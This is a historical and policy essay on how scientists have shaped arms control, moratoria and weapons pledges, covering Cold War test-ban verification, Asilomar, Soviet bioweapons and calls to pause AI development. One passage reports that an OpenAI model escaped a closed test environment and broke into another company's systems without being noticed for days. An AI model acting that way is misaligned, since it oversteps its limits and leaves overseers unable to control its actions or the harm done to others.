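The contacts from the 1960s proved useful again after President Reagan proposed a space-based missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in March 1983. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov organised a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether its members had changed their minds about missile defence. Jeremy Stone drafted the reply, which said they had not. He had pressed for the ABM Treaty on five visits to Moscow in the late 1960s, according to von Hippel (2013) in *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers*. Von Hippel chaired the Federation at the time and took part in much of what followed.

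The American physicist Richard Garwin helped the Soviet group understand the weaknesses of the American proposals. In 1984 the group advised the Soviet Union to develop cheap countermeasures instead of copying Reagan's programme. Velikhov, an expert on powerful lasers, had also led a critical review of the Soviet proposals in 1983 and could judge them for himself. He was a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and publicly called missile defence "sheer fantasy". Over the next two years the Soviet government phased out most of the space-defence programmes that Gorbachev had inherited. These cuts came after the scientists' advice, but the cost of the programmes was a reason to drop them in any case.

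The same people then turned to nuclear testing. On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests, to begin on 6 August. The Reagan administration refused to join, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt. American opponents of a test ban claimed that setting off an underground explosion in a huge cavern could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 300, so that a 30-kiloton test could look like a 0.1-kiloton one.

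Von Hippel thought that seismic instruments could detect explosions better than the critics claimed. In 1979 a seismic station in Norway had recorded a half-kiloton explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, about 4,000 kilometres away, during an earthquake near Alaska. The earthquake dominated the slower vibrations, but the explosion stood out in the faster ones. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev the recording in July 1986. Seismometers closer to the site could pick up more of these faster vibrations.

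*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how Americans came to install such instruments. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, and said that "we do not need anyone's permission to make it." At a Moscow workshop the following May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed jointly run stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov still sought his government's approval, over a weekend, and then signed an agreement with Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chair. On 9 July 1986, American and Soviet seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan and began to set up the first of three stations.

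The Americans' quick arrival mattered, if Velikhov's account is right. Gorbachev asked Velikhov to brief the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, and many members disliked such openness when the Americans were offering nothing in return. Afterwards Gorbachev wondered whether the project should go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had answered, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" Gorbachev could still have sent the Americans home, so the project also depended on his willingness to let them stay.

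Gorbachev had stopped testing nine months before the workshop, so the NRDC agreement cannot have caused the halt. The agreement allowed foreigners to bring seismometers near one of the most secret sites in the Soviet Union, and gave American supporters of a test ban something to show their colleagues. Congressman Edward Markey displayed one of the seismographs in the House of Representatives. In August 1986 the House voted for a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union reciprocated.

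The Senate did not follow for six years, and both countries tested again before it did. The last Soviet test was in October 1990 and the last American one in September 1992. The next month, President George H. W. Bush signed a spending bill that included a halt to testing. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. The NRDC project had weakened the objection that nobody could verify a ban, but the end of the Cold War weakened many others.

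The contrast between Moscow and Washington fits Evangelista's paradox. One adviser with access to Gorbachev got American instruments into Kazakhstan within about two months. Americans could lobby Congress openly, but they needed majorities in both chambers and a president who would not veto the legislation.

The project also suited Gorbachev, who wanted to show that his moratorium was genuine. The scientists could serve his purposes and still have influence by making possible something he could not have done without them. They supplied the equipment, the foreign witnesses and a plan that did not need Reagan's consent. Politburo notes from the summer of 1986 could confirm Velikhov's story. Evidence that Soviet officials had already planned to admit foreign monitors would suggest that the scientists mattered less.

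### American and Chinese experts on AI

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing held their first round of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on military AI in October 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the early work. By June 2026 there had been 14 rounds and three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from the Tsinghua centre.

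Differences in terminology can hide disagreements between scientists in rival states. In 2018 China told the CCW that an unacceptable autonomous weapon was one that, among other things, nobody could stop once it had started. An American scientist using the ICRC's much broader definition could agree with a Chinese colleague to ban "autonomous weapons" and find later that they had meant different weapons.

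The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, mainly bring together prominent computer scientists and experts on AI governance. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, take steps to gain undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its developers about its ability to do any of these things.

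These red lines limit what AI systems should be able to do, whoever owns them, but they do not restrict most military AI. For example, a drone could find and kill soldiers by itself without crossing any of the five.

American and Chinese AI safety specialists now also do some similar work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). The dialogues could have led to this similarity, but the specialists could also have reached similar ideas on their own, since they read the same papers and test similar models.

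Official talks have been harder. The United States and China held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from American controls on technology exports. The meeting made no meaningful progress. Rathjens and Shchukin, by contrast, could discuss in 1967 whether one weapon had led to another because both understood the weapons.

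### The leaders' statements of 2024 and 2026

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Supporters of unofficial talks see this as a success. Qi Haotian of Peking University, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that such dialogues "have had tangible policy impact".

That influence has a plausible route, because the Tsinghua centre does research for China's foreign ministry and its experts had been discussing AI and international security with Americans for five years when Biden and Xi met. But Qi names no decision that the dialogues changed, and recommends that both countries remove bureaucratic barriers so that the experts' ideas can reach military decision-makers. The Beijing red lines are an unlikely source, since none of them concerns who decides to launch a nuclear weapon.

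Officials had also made the same request directly. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to human control over nuclear weapons decisions, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. As with Foster's lunch in 1964, a rival government heard the idea from officials as well as from scholars. The unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials see the request as harmless or useful, but Beijing would have known about it without them. Memos from the Tsinghua centre to the foreign ministry, with the ministry's comments and early drafts of the statement, would be the best evidence of the talks' effect.

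The statement required little of either side. Neither government had said it wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, and the two leaders did not agree on a way to check compliance. The statement also did not rule out AI in other parts of nuclear forces, such as early warning. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic.

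In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI guardrails, two years after the meeting in Geneva. Three American researchers had visited Shanghai and Beijing from 22 to 28 April to discuss the danger that people might lose control of advanced AI. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), the three describe their work as the kind of foundation that serious dialogue requires.

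That trip deserves only limited credit, because while the three were still in China, the Wall Street Journal reported that AI would be on the summit's agenda and that the Trump administration was already monitoring such risks. Singer points to another cause, which is that new American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same, so both governments had a reason to talk regardless of what the researchers said. Kelly and colleagues may still have helped Chinese experts understand American concerns, and they met some officials as well as researchers.

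In June 2026, a month after the summit, the more specific measures were still proposals. Qi suggested a channel for AI incidents, through which each military could quickly tell the other that something had gone wrong, which systems were affected, whether the signals might be fake and what it was doing to contain the problem. This could prevent an accident from starting a war, but it would not stop either side from building a weapon. The wider CCW talks on autonomous weapons were still unresolved in November 2026.

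### Who is not in the room

Xiao and colleagues describe the people in these unofficial talks as scientists, scholars, policy experts and retired officers. Some know their armed forces well, such as Beall, who was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. But the list does not include the engineers who now write targeting software for the PLA or the US armed forces. Their refusal to work on a weapons project would affect it most directly, and they know best which limits would be practical.

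Weapons specialists did take part in some of the Cold War talks, and one meeting led to a large uranium sale. From 1990 to 1993, American and Soviet (later Russian) organisers held workshops that included scientists from the weapons laboratories. At one in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an American physicist who had studied the uranium market, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet weapons physicist and deputy minister of atomic energy, that the Soviet Union dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Mikhailov liked the idea and soon became Russia's atomic energy minister. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia sold the United States fuel made from 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, for roughly $17 billion, according to von Hippel and colleagues. Russia badly needed the money, which made the proposal easier to accept than a request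 to give up a weapon it wanted.

Military engineers would be harder to bring into talks on AI. They work with secrets, and their governments may fear that they will reveal too much or come home with doubts. Sun advises China and the United States to build on the principles they already share rather than rush into substantive military talks.

Russian researchers are missing too. The Tsinghua centre runs separate dialogues with Americans and with Europeans, but lists none with Russians. Sun says China and the United States should encourage other nuclear powers, including Russia, to accept human control over nuclear weapons. Russia is using AI-equipped drones in Ukraine, and the war has cut many of the scientific ties through which an argument could reach the drones' designers.

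## Moratoria called by scientists

In a moratorium, scientists stop the work before discussing rules for it, whereas laboratories keep working during unofficial talks, even if those talks change what a rival's experts believe. Usually a small group names the experiments that worry them and asks colleagues everywhere to hold off. Most comply, partly because they share the concern and partly because their peers will review their papers and grant applications. Journals can reject papers from anyone who carries on, and funders can withdraw their money. The moratorium ends when there are rules for resuming the experiments.

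Biologists set the pattern for scientist-led moratoria in the 1970s with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms). In the same years the Soviet Union was using the new genetics to expand a secret biological weapons programme, so the civilian norm did not restrain its military laboratories.

### The letter of 1974

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Robert Pollack, a virologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the work from one of Berg's students. He feared that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and spread from the laboratory to people. According to *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (Rowe, 2026), Berg at first thought this was absurd. But he could not say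 that the risk was zero, and he put the next experiments on hold.

Others moved ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to do so.

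The result was an open letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter asked for caution, but not a pause, in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

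Cohen and Boyer were among the 11 signers, so some of the people with the most to lose from a pause were asking for it. The signers admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would postpone worthwhile experiments.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that all of them observed the moratorium. This is hard to prove because nobody inspected laboratories. Still, university biologists had little use for results they couldn't publish, and publishing would have exposed the breach.

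### From Asilomar to the guidelines

About 150 scientists, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the letter, now wanted everyone to get on with their experiments. Most participants agreed that the work should resume, but with precautions.

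The summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), matched each kind of experiment to one of four levels of containment. These ranged from little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks, showers on leaving and treatment of all waste. Berg and colleagues put most faith in a biological barrier, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including work with toxin genes or genes from the most dangerous pathogens, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

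The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in July 1976. One category required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the lab. Legislators proposed various laws on the research in the 1970s, but passed none at the federal level. The NIH could still enforce its guidelines by withdrawing funding, because it paid for the vast majority of the projects. It relaxed the rules within a few years, once experience suggested that the dangers were small.

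In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the biologist and historian Cobb (2025) writes that the participants agreed to regulate themselves because they feared harsher federal rules. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly tried to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the whole effort would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

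### Why Asilomar left out weapons

"We didn't discuss biological warfare," Berg said in a later interview that Rowe quotes. David Baltimore, another organiser, explained that they had believed, "somewhat naively", that every country was keeping to the treaty banning biological weapons.

The historian Susan Wright gives a less innocent explanation for the omission. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, she argues that the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary safety controls, so the organisers had to exclude questions about future military, industrial and medical uses. Both explanations may be right, since people who think a treaty has solved a problem have an easy reason to leave it off a crowded agenda.

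The narrow agenda probably helped the meeting to succeed. Scientists who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree in four days on airlocks and weakened bacteria. Including arms control would have brought in governments and perhaps prevented any agreement. But rules against accidents do little to restrain a laboratory that is deliberately making dangerous bacteria.

### Ovchinnikov's proposal

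The Soviet Union had such laboratories and was building more. Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the Communist Party leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme two years earlier.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, did more than any other scientist to bring about the expansion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs his campaign, mostly from interviews with people who worked in the programme. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics. Ovchinnikov probably concluded that only a military argument would bring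 in money fast enough to catch up. As a scientific adviser to the Politburo, he was well placed to make that argument.

In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Party's Central Committee a memorandum on the need to use modern biotechnology for weapons, modelled on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for nuclear ones. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. He had never read the memorandum but knew of it from friends in the Academy. People also attributed to Ovchinnikov the remark that nobody would pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though he may never have said it. Even so, Zilinskas found that the former weapons scientists nearly all agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential advocate. The General Staff made the final decisions on military technology,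 and the programme's main supporter there was General Yefim Smirnov.

Several of those scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and wanted influence and funds for his field. If so, the Soviet weapons programme grew partly because a scientist wanted to rescue civilian biology. Scientists' advice did change what the state built, the last of the three links on which restraint depends, but it led to more weapons.

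By Leitenberg's count, the programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Its scientists tried to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics and evaded vaccines. The 1974 letter had asked biologists to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics because the resulting infections might be untreatable, and Soviet weapons designers wanted such bacteria for the same reason. The programme also benefited from the openness of Western science. In 1980 it sent a young scientist, Sergei Popov, to the University of Cambridge for six months to learn how to synthesise DNA. According to Rowe, his hosts did not know the purpose of the visit.

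The Soviet leadership made its decision more than two years before the letter appeared, so the moratorium could not have prevented it. The moratorium might have slowed or narrowed the programme afterwards, but there is no sign that it did. The Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted of strains without genetic modification, probably because the engineering was hard. American restraint had not impressed the leadership either. After 1969 an American double agent passed on false reports that the United States was continuing its programme in secret, but Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that these reports did not affect the decision.

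The case is a limited test of shared norms. The Asilomar rules concerned accidents and never mentioned weapons, so Soviet weapons scientists could continue their work without rejecting the rules. The laboratory safety norm did not spread by itself into secret military work. A norm aimed directly at weapons might have worked better, though the Soviet Union also broke the treaty that banned biological weapons.

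### What the Soviet delegates knew

A Soviet delegation took part in the Asilomar meeting. A photograph at the National Library of Medicine identifies the delegation's head as "A.A. Bayov", the molecular biologist Aleksandr Baev. Baev was close to these events. He was Ovchinnikov's colleague at the Academy and in 1972 had helped found the first Soviet laboratory for the molecular biology and genetics of microorganisms.

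Baev followed the same research as the Americans. In a recollection that Zilinskas quotes, he traced his interest in genetic engineering to a 1969 *Nature* paper in which Jonathan Beckwith's group at Harvard reported isolating a bacterial gene. Members of that group had publicly warned that governments might misuse such work. Baev saw their paper and the news that Congress was giving geneticists $10 million as signs that he should prepare his own laboratory for developments in the field.

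Cobb states that the "affable" Soviet delegates were involved in the secret weapons programme, but cites no document. Baev's rank makes it plausible that he knew something. Leitenberg lists a small circle of senior Academy scientists among those who kept the programme going, and Pasechnik was certain that Ovchinnikov had needed the support of highly placed academicians before sending his memorandum. But secrets within the programme were carefully compartmentalised, and even managers in Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the research, lacked clearance to learn about high-level decisions. The Soviet documents from the time remain classified.

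The evidence therefore justifies suspicion of Baev but does not establish what he or any other delegate knew in February 1975. A dated list of the scientists cleared for the programme could settle that question. The delegates' hosts could not have learned of the programme from how they behaved, because any who knew about it kept it secret through four days of discussions on safety, and any who did not know could sincerely support rules that their own government was ignoring. Western governments got their first detailed account of the programme from Pasechnik, 14 years later.

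### Bird flu, edited babies and mirror life

Three later groups of biologists tried to repeat what Berg had done, and scientists in China played a part each time.

The first case began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on work to make the virus more transmissible. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka and Chen Hualan, who headed a leading flu laboratory in Harbin, China.

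The pause lasted a year. Both papers came out in 2012, after the board had changed its mind, and in January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules. Laboratories with American funding had to wait until the US government finished its rules. In May 2013, Chen's team reported that it had combined H5N1 with a human flu virus and that some of the hybrids spread through the air between guinea pigs. Several Western scientists called the work reckless. The paper appeared after the pause, but its publication date does not show when the experiments took place.

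In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and it resumed in December 2017. By 2014 the funder was deciding when to pause, and researchers who disagreed had little choice.

The restraint on heritable gene editing was looser from the start. By 2015 scientists had a cheap and precise tool, CRISPR, that could change the DNA of a human embryo and its descendants. That spring Berg and Baltimore were among those who urged colleagues not to try this in patients. In December the American academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start pregnancies until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. They did not use the word "moratorium", and a 2017 report from the American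 academies left open the possibility of trials under strict conditions.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to try to protect them from HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

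After the announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including several at Chinese institutions, called for an explicit moratorium. Berg, who had signed the recombinant DNA letter 45 years earlier, was among them. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but the health ministry called this premature. International summits have continued to oppose the practice, which is illegal in most countries, as Cobb notes.

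Mirror life is the only one of the three that nobody could yet make when scientists warned against it. Many of the molecules in living things are either left- or right-handed, like gloves. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise it, and few natural enemies could consume it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating one, which they thought was at least a decade away. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards making a mirror cell. She said the first Asilomar meeting discussed combining properties of existing organisms, whereas biologists may now be able to "engineer something that doesn't exist in nature from scratch" (Michigan Public, 2025).

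Several of the 38 worked in China. But Zhu Ting of Westlake University in Hangzhou, whose group has built some of the most advanced mirror-image enzymes, defended research on mirror molecules. These break down slowly in the body and could be used to make long-lasting drugs. The 38 also allowed for such work in their warning. Deciding where to draw the line is harder, because each better enzyme is both a possible tool for medicine and a step towards a mirror cell.

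In February 2025 about 300 people, including scientists from China, met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting, which had no Chinese delegates. The participants produced 27 public appeals, some of them on mirror life and biological weapons, and each needed the support of only about a tenth of those present. According to Cobb, the appeals on mirror life and other specific threats were meant as a starting point for regulation. In 2026 mirror life is in much the same position as recombinant DNA after the 1974 letter. Scientists have named an experiment and asked researchers to hold off on it, but there is no equivalent of the NIH guidelines.

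| Pause | Work it covered | Who called for it | Duration | Known breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of gene transfer | 11 scientists in the United States | Seven months for most work, then rules | None by civilian laboratories |
| H5N1, 2012 | Making the virus more transmissible | 39 flu researchers | One year, longer with US funding | None |
| Heritable gene editing, from 2015 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Several groups and summits | Open-ended | He Jiankui, announced in 2018 |
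| Mirror life, from 2024 | Creating a mirror organism | 38 scientists | Open-ended | None, but nobody could yet do it |

### Why some pauses hold

A pause is much less likely to hold when many laboratories could break it. Suppose each laboratory that could do an experiment has a 1% chance of breaking the pause, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is about 82% with 20 laboratories and less than 1% with 500. Only a few groups could do the H5N1 experiments, and most of them knew one another. But CRISPR was cheap, and thousands of laboratories and fertility clinics had some of the skills that He Jiankui needed.

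A pause also holds better when a breach is hard to hide or worthless if hidden. The biologists of 1974 and 2012 needed to publish their work, so a secret breach would have been of little use to them. He Jiankui also wanted recognition, and his preparations to announce his experiment helped expose it. This made it possible to punish him, but the twins had already been born. Soviet weapons scientists did not need to publish, and their employers rewarded them for keeping quiet.

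Scientists who joined the pauses that held also gave up little. Flu researchers could study other things for a year, and in 1974 no company yet sold a product made with recombinant DNA. Most couples who carry an inherited disease can already avoid passing it on by screening embryos, so even the ban on heritable editing deprives few patients of their only option. Maas's warning against crediting restraint when a technology was simply unattractive applies here. These cases show that scientists can forgo research for a few months, or forgo a technology with little immediate use. The Soviet leadership, by contrast, thought it was behind a rival in a weapon that might matter in war, and so believed it had much to lose by waiting.

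### Calls to pause AI

The best-known attempt to apply this model to AI came in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. In an open letter, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

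None of the leading companies paused. Elon Musk, one of the most prominent signers, announced a new AI company that July, before the six months were up. The letter had many more signatures than Berg's, but few came from people running the projects it asked to pause. There was also no equivalent of the NIH, since the companies raised their own money and did not need a journal to accept their work.

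*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, had the signers that the earlier letter lacked. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By 2 August, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies had signed it (Willison, 2026). OpenAI also supported the aim as a company, in a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

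The employees were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

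But the letter asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" now. Berg's letter had asked for a committee, a meeting and an immediate halt to named experiments. The AI employees' request was much like the first two but did not include a halt.

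AI meets one of the conditions for a successful pause fairly well, because training the most advanced models takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies can do it. This is why 1,324 employees could include senior people from most of the leading American companies. Their participation does not bring in Chinese developers, and many people believe that an American pause would give China the lead.

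Outsiders also cannot see all of this work, because companies keep some models internal. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research system that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. If a company can take days to notice what its own model has done, a rival abroad could easily miss a secret training run.

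The biggest difference between AI today and biology in 1974 is the effect of waiting. An AI company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and investors to competitors within months, so the signers' request for government help has a practical purpose. If they would slow down once they could check that everyone else had, their situation is closer to an assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, and reliable verification could be enough to change what they do. However, they might also find it convenient to support a slowdown that depends on a verification system nobody has built.

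Governments can already stop some AI work. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration's export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Those measures restricted who could use finished models but did not stop companies from training new ones.

The 2023 letter concerned the most powerful general models, whoever used them, and the 2026 letter concerned the automation of AI research. Neither called for a moratorium on military AI. A pause of either kind might delay military uses that depend on the newest models, such as software that helps staff officers plan, but it would not stop an engineer from putting an older image-recognition program into a drone that chooses its own targets.

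A moratorium on autonomous weapons would also lack most of the advantages Berg had. Many contractors and armed forces have the necessary skills, and they don't need to publish their results. The NIH could enforce its rules because biologists depended on its money, whereas defence ministries pay weapons engineers to finish the work.

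## Pledges not to work on weapons

Engineers can pledge not to work on a weapon even if they cannot get their whole field to stop. Such abstention pledges could slow the weapon's development in three ways. If enough qualified people sign, the project may lose skills it needs. The signers may also turn voters, legislators or customers against the weapon, making it politically harder to pursue. Finally, engineers in a rival state may take the pledge as a sign that their counterparts are holding back, which could persuade them to do the same.

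These effects call for different signers. A pledge deprives a project of skill only if most of the people it could hire sign, since a ministry can usually do without many of them. To create political pressure, a pledge needs famous or numerous signers, but they need not know how to build a weapon. A pledge works as a signal only if engineers abroad hear of it and believe it, and they have more reason to believe signers who gave up money or a job. For example, an astronomer's pledge never to design torpedoes may help to change a vote in parliament, but it gives a rival navy no information.

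### Eighteen West German physicists

On 5 April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons as a further development of artillery. His government was considering them for its new army, the Bundeswehr. A week later, eighteen nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, published a protest. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, another of the eighteen, wrote most of it. The majority of the group had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project.

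In the English text in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, the eighteen signatories explained that a single tactical nuclear weapon would do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb helped to keep the peace, but did not trust it to do so in the long run. They had no advice for the great powers, but thought a small country like theirs would be safest without any nuclear weapons. They all refused to help make, test or use such weapons, but wanted to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy.

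The government lost almost nothing by their refusal. Five days later the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that nobody had proposed that German scientists make nuclear weapons, according to Hansard (1957). West Germany had already promised in the Paris treaties not to manufacture them, and the Bundeswehr would rely on American warheads. The refusal might have mattered later that year, when the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, secretly negotiated with France and Italy about producing nuclear weapons together, but Charles de Gaulle ended French participation in 1958, soon after he took power.

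The promise to continue peaceful research also weakened the refusal. One of the eighteen, Otto Haxel, had said in 1952 that every uranium power station was inevitably also a factory for nuclear explosives, and that no government would pass up the plutonium in a crisis. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, a history of the declaration, sees this as a serious inconsistency, because scientists who wanted to deny their government the means to make a bomb would have had to give up reactors as well. Lorenz argues that conscience was only one of several motives, and that some signers also wanted the public to think well of nuclear energy.

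The declaration had a much larger political effect. Strauss accused the eighteen of helping communism, but even conservative newspapers praised them, and Adenauer invited five of them to the chancellery. Two generals explained the military balance on a world map. Adenauer then suggested a joint statement, and his spokesman produced a draft he had prepared in advance. The final version presented the protest as a message to all the world's governments and left out the argument that West Germany would be safest without nuclear weapons. In return, the physicists got little more than an assurance that the Bundeswehr would receive no nuclear weapons for 18 to 24 months.

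Pascual Jordan, a physicist who had helped found quantum mechanics with two of the eighteen, sided with Adenauer's party. He wrote a pamphlet against the eighteen that had a print run of 100,000, and called their declaration an invitation to collective suicide. The party gave him a promising place on its list for the next election, and he sat in parliament for four years without making a speech.

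The share of West Germans who opposed nuclear weapons for the Bundeswehr rose from 49% in a 1956 poll to 64% in April 1957. Lorenz thinks the declaration contributed to this change but cannot prove it. Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and Nobel peace laureate, also broadcast a warning about nuclear weapons that month. The opposition parties took up the issue, but in September Adenauer's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies won 50.2% of the vote, because most voters were more afraid of the Soviet Union.

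In March 1958 the West German parliament voted to equip the army with nuclear weapons, as Time reported. Lloyd's answer in Hansard (1958) gave the conditions that NATO had to want this and that Germany would not control the warheads. About 325,000 people demonstrated against nuclear weapons that spring, but the policy the eighteen had opposed went ahead, and by December German units were training with the new equipment. West Germany's lasting decision not to build its own bomb was older than the eighteen's declaration, although admirers have since credited them with it.

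The declaration drew a friendly but weak response from across the Cold War divide. Physicists in East Germany sent a message of solidarity and called for an end to nuclear tests, but Lorenz does not report that they refused any work. Their support also carried little risk, since their own government opposed a nuclear-armed Bundeswehr. In West Germany, the East's approval was a liability for the eighteen signatories, whose action Adenauer regarded as a gift to Soviet Russia.

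### American academics refuse Star Wars money

The American boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space, was a better test of whether a pledge can deprive a project of skilled people. Reagan's officials began an energetic drive to recruit university scientists in spring 1985. In mid-June two physicists at Cornell University, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, began circulating a petition against SDI, which critics called Star Wars, according to Physics Today.

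The signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", meaning money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. In the version reproduced by the American Physical Society, their reason was political. They argued that each researcher who took the money would lend a university's good name to a dubious programme, just when its managers needed prestigious partners to win over Congress. They hoped their refusal would persuade the public and Congress to withdraw support. They did not address colleagues in the Soviet Union.

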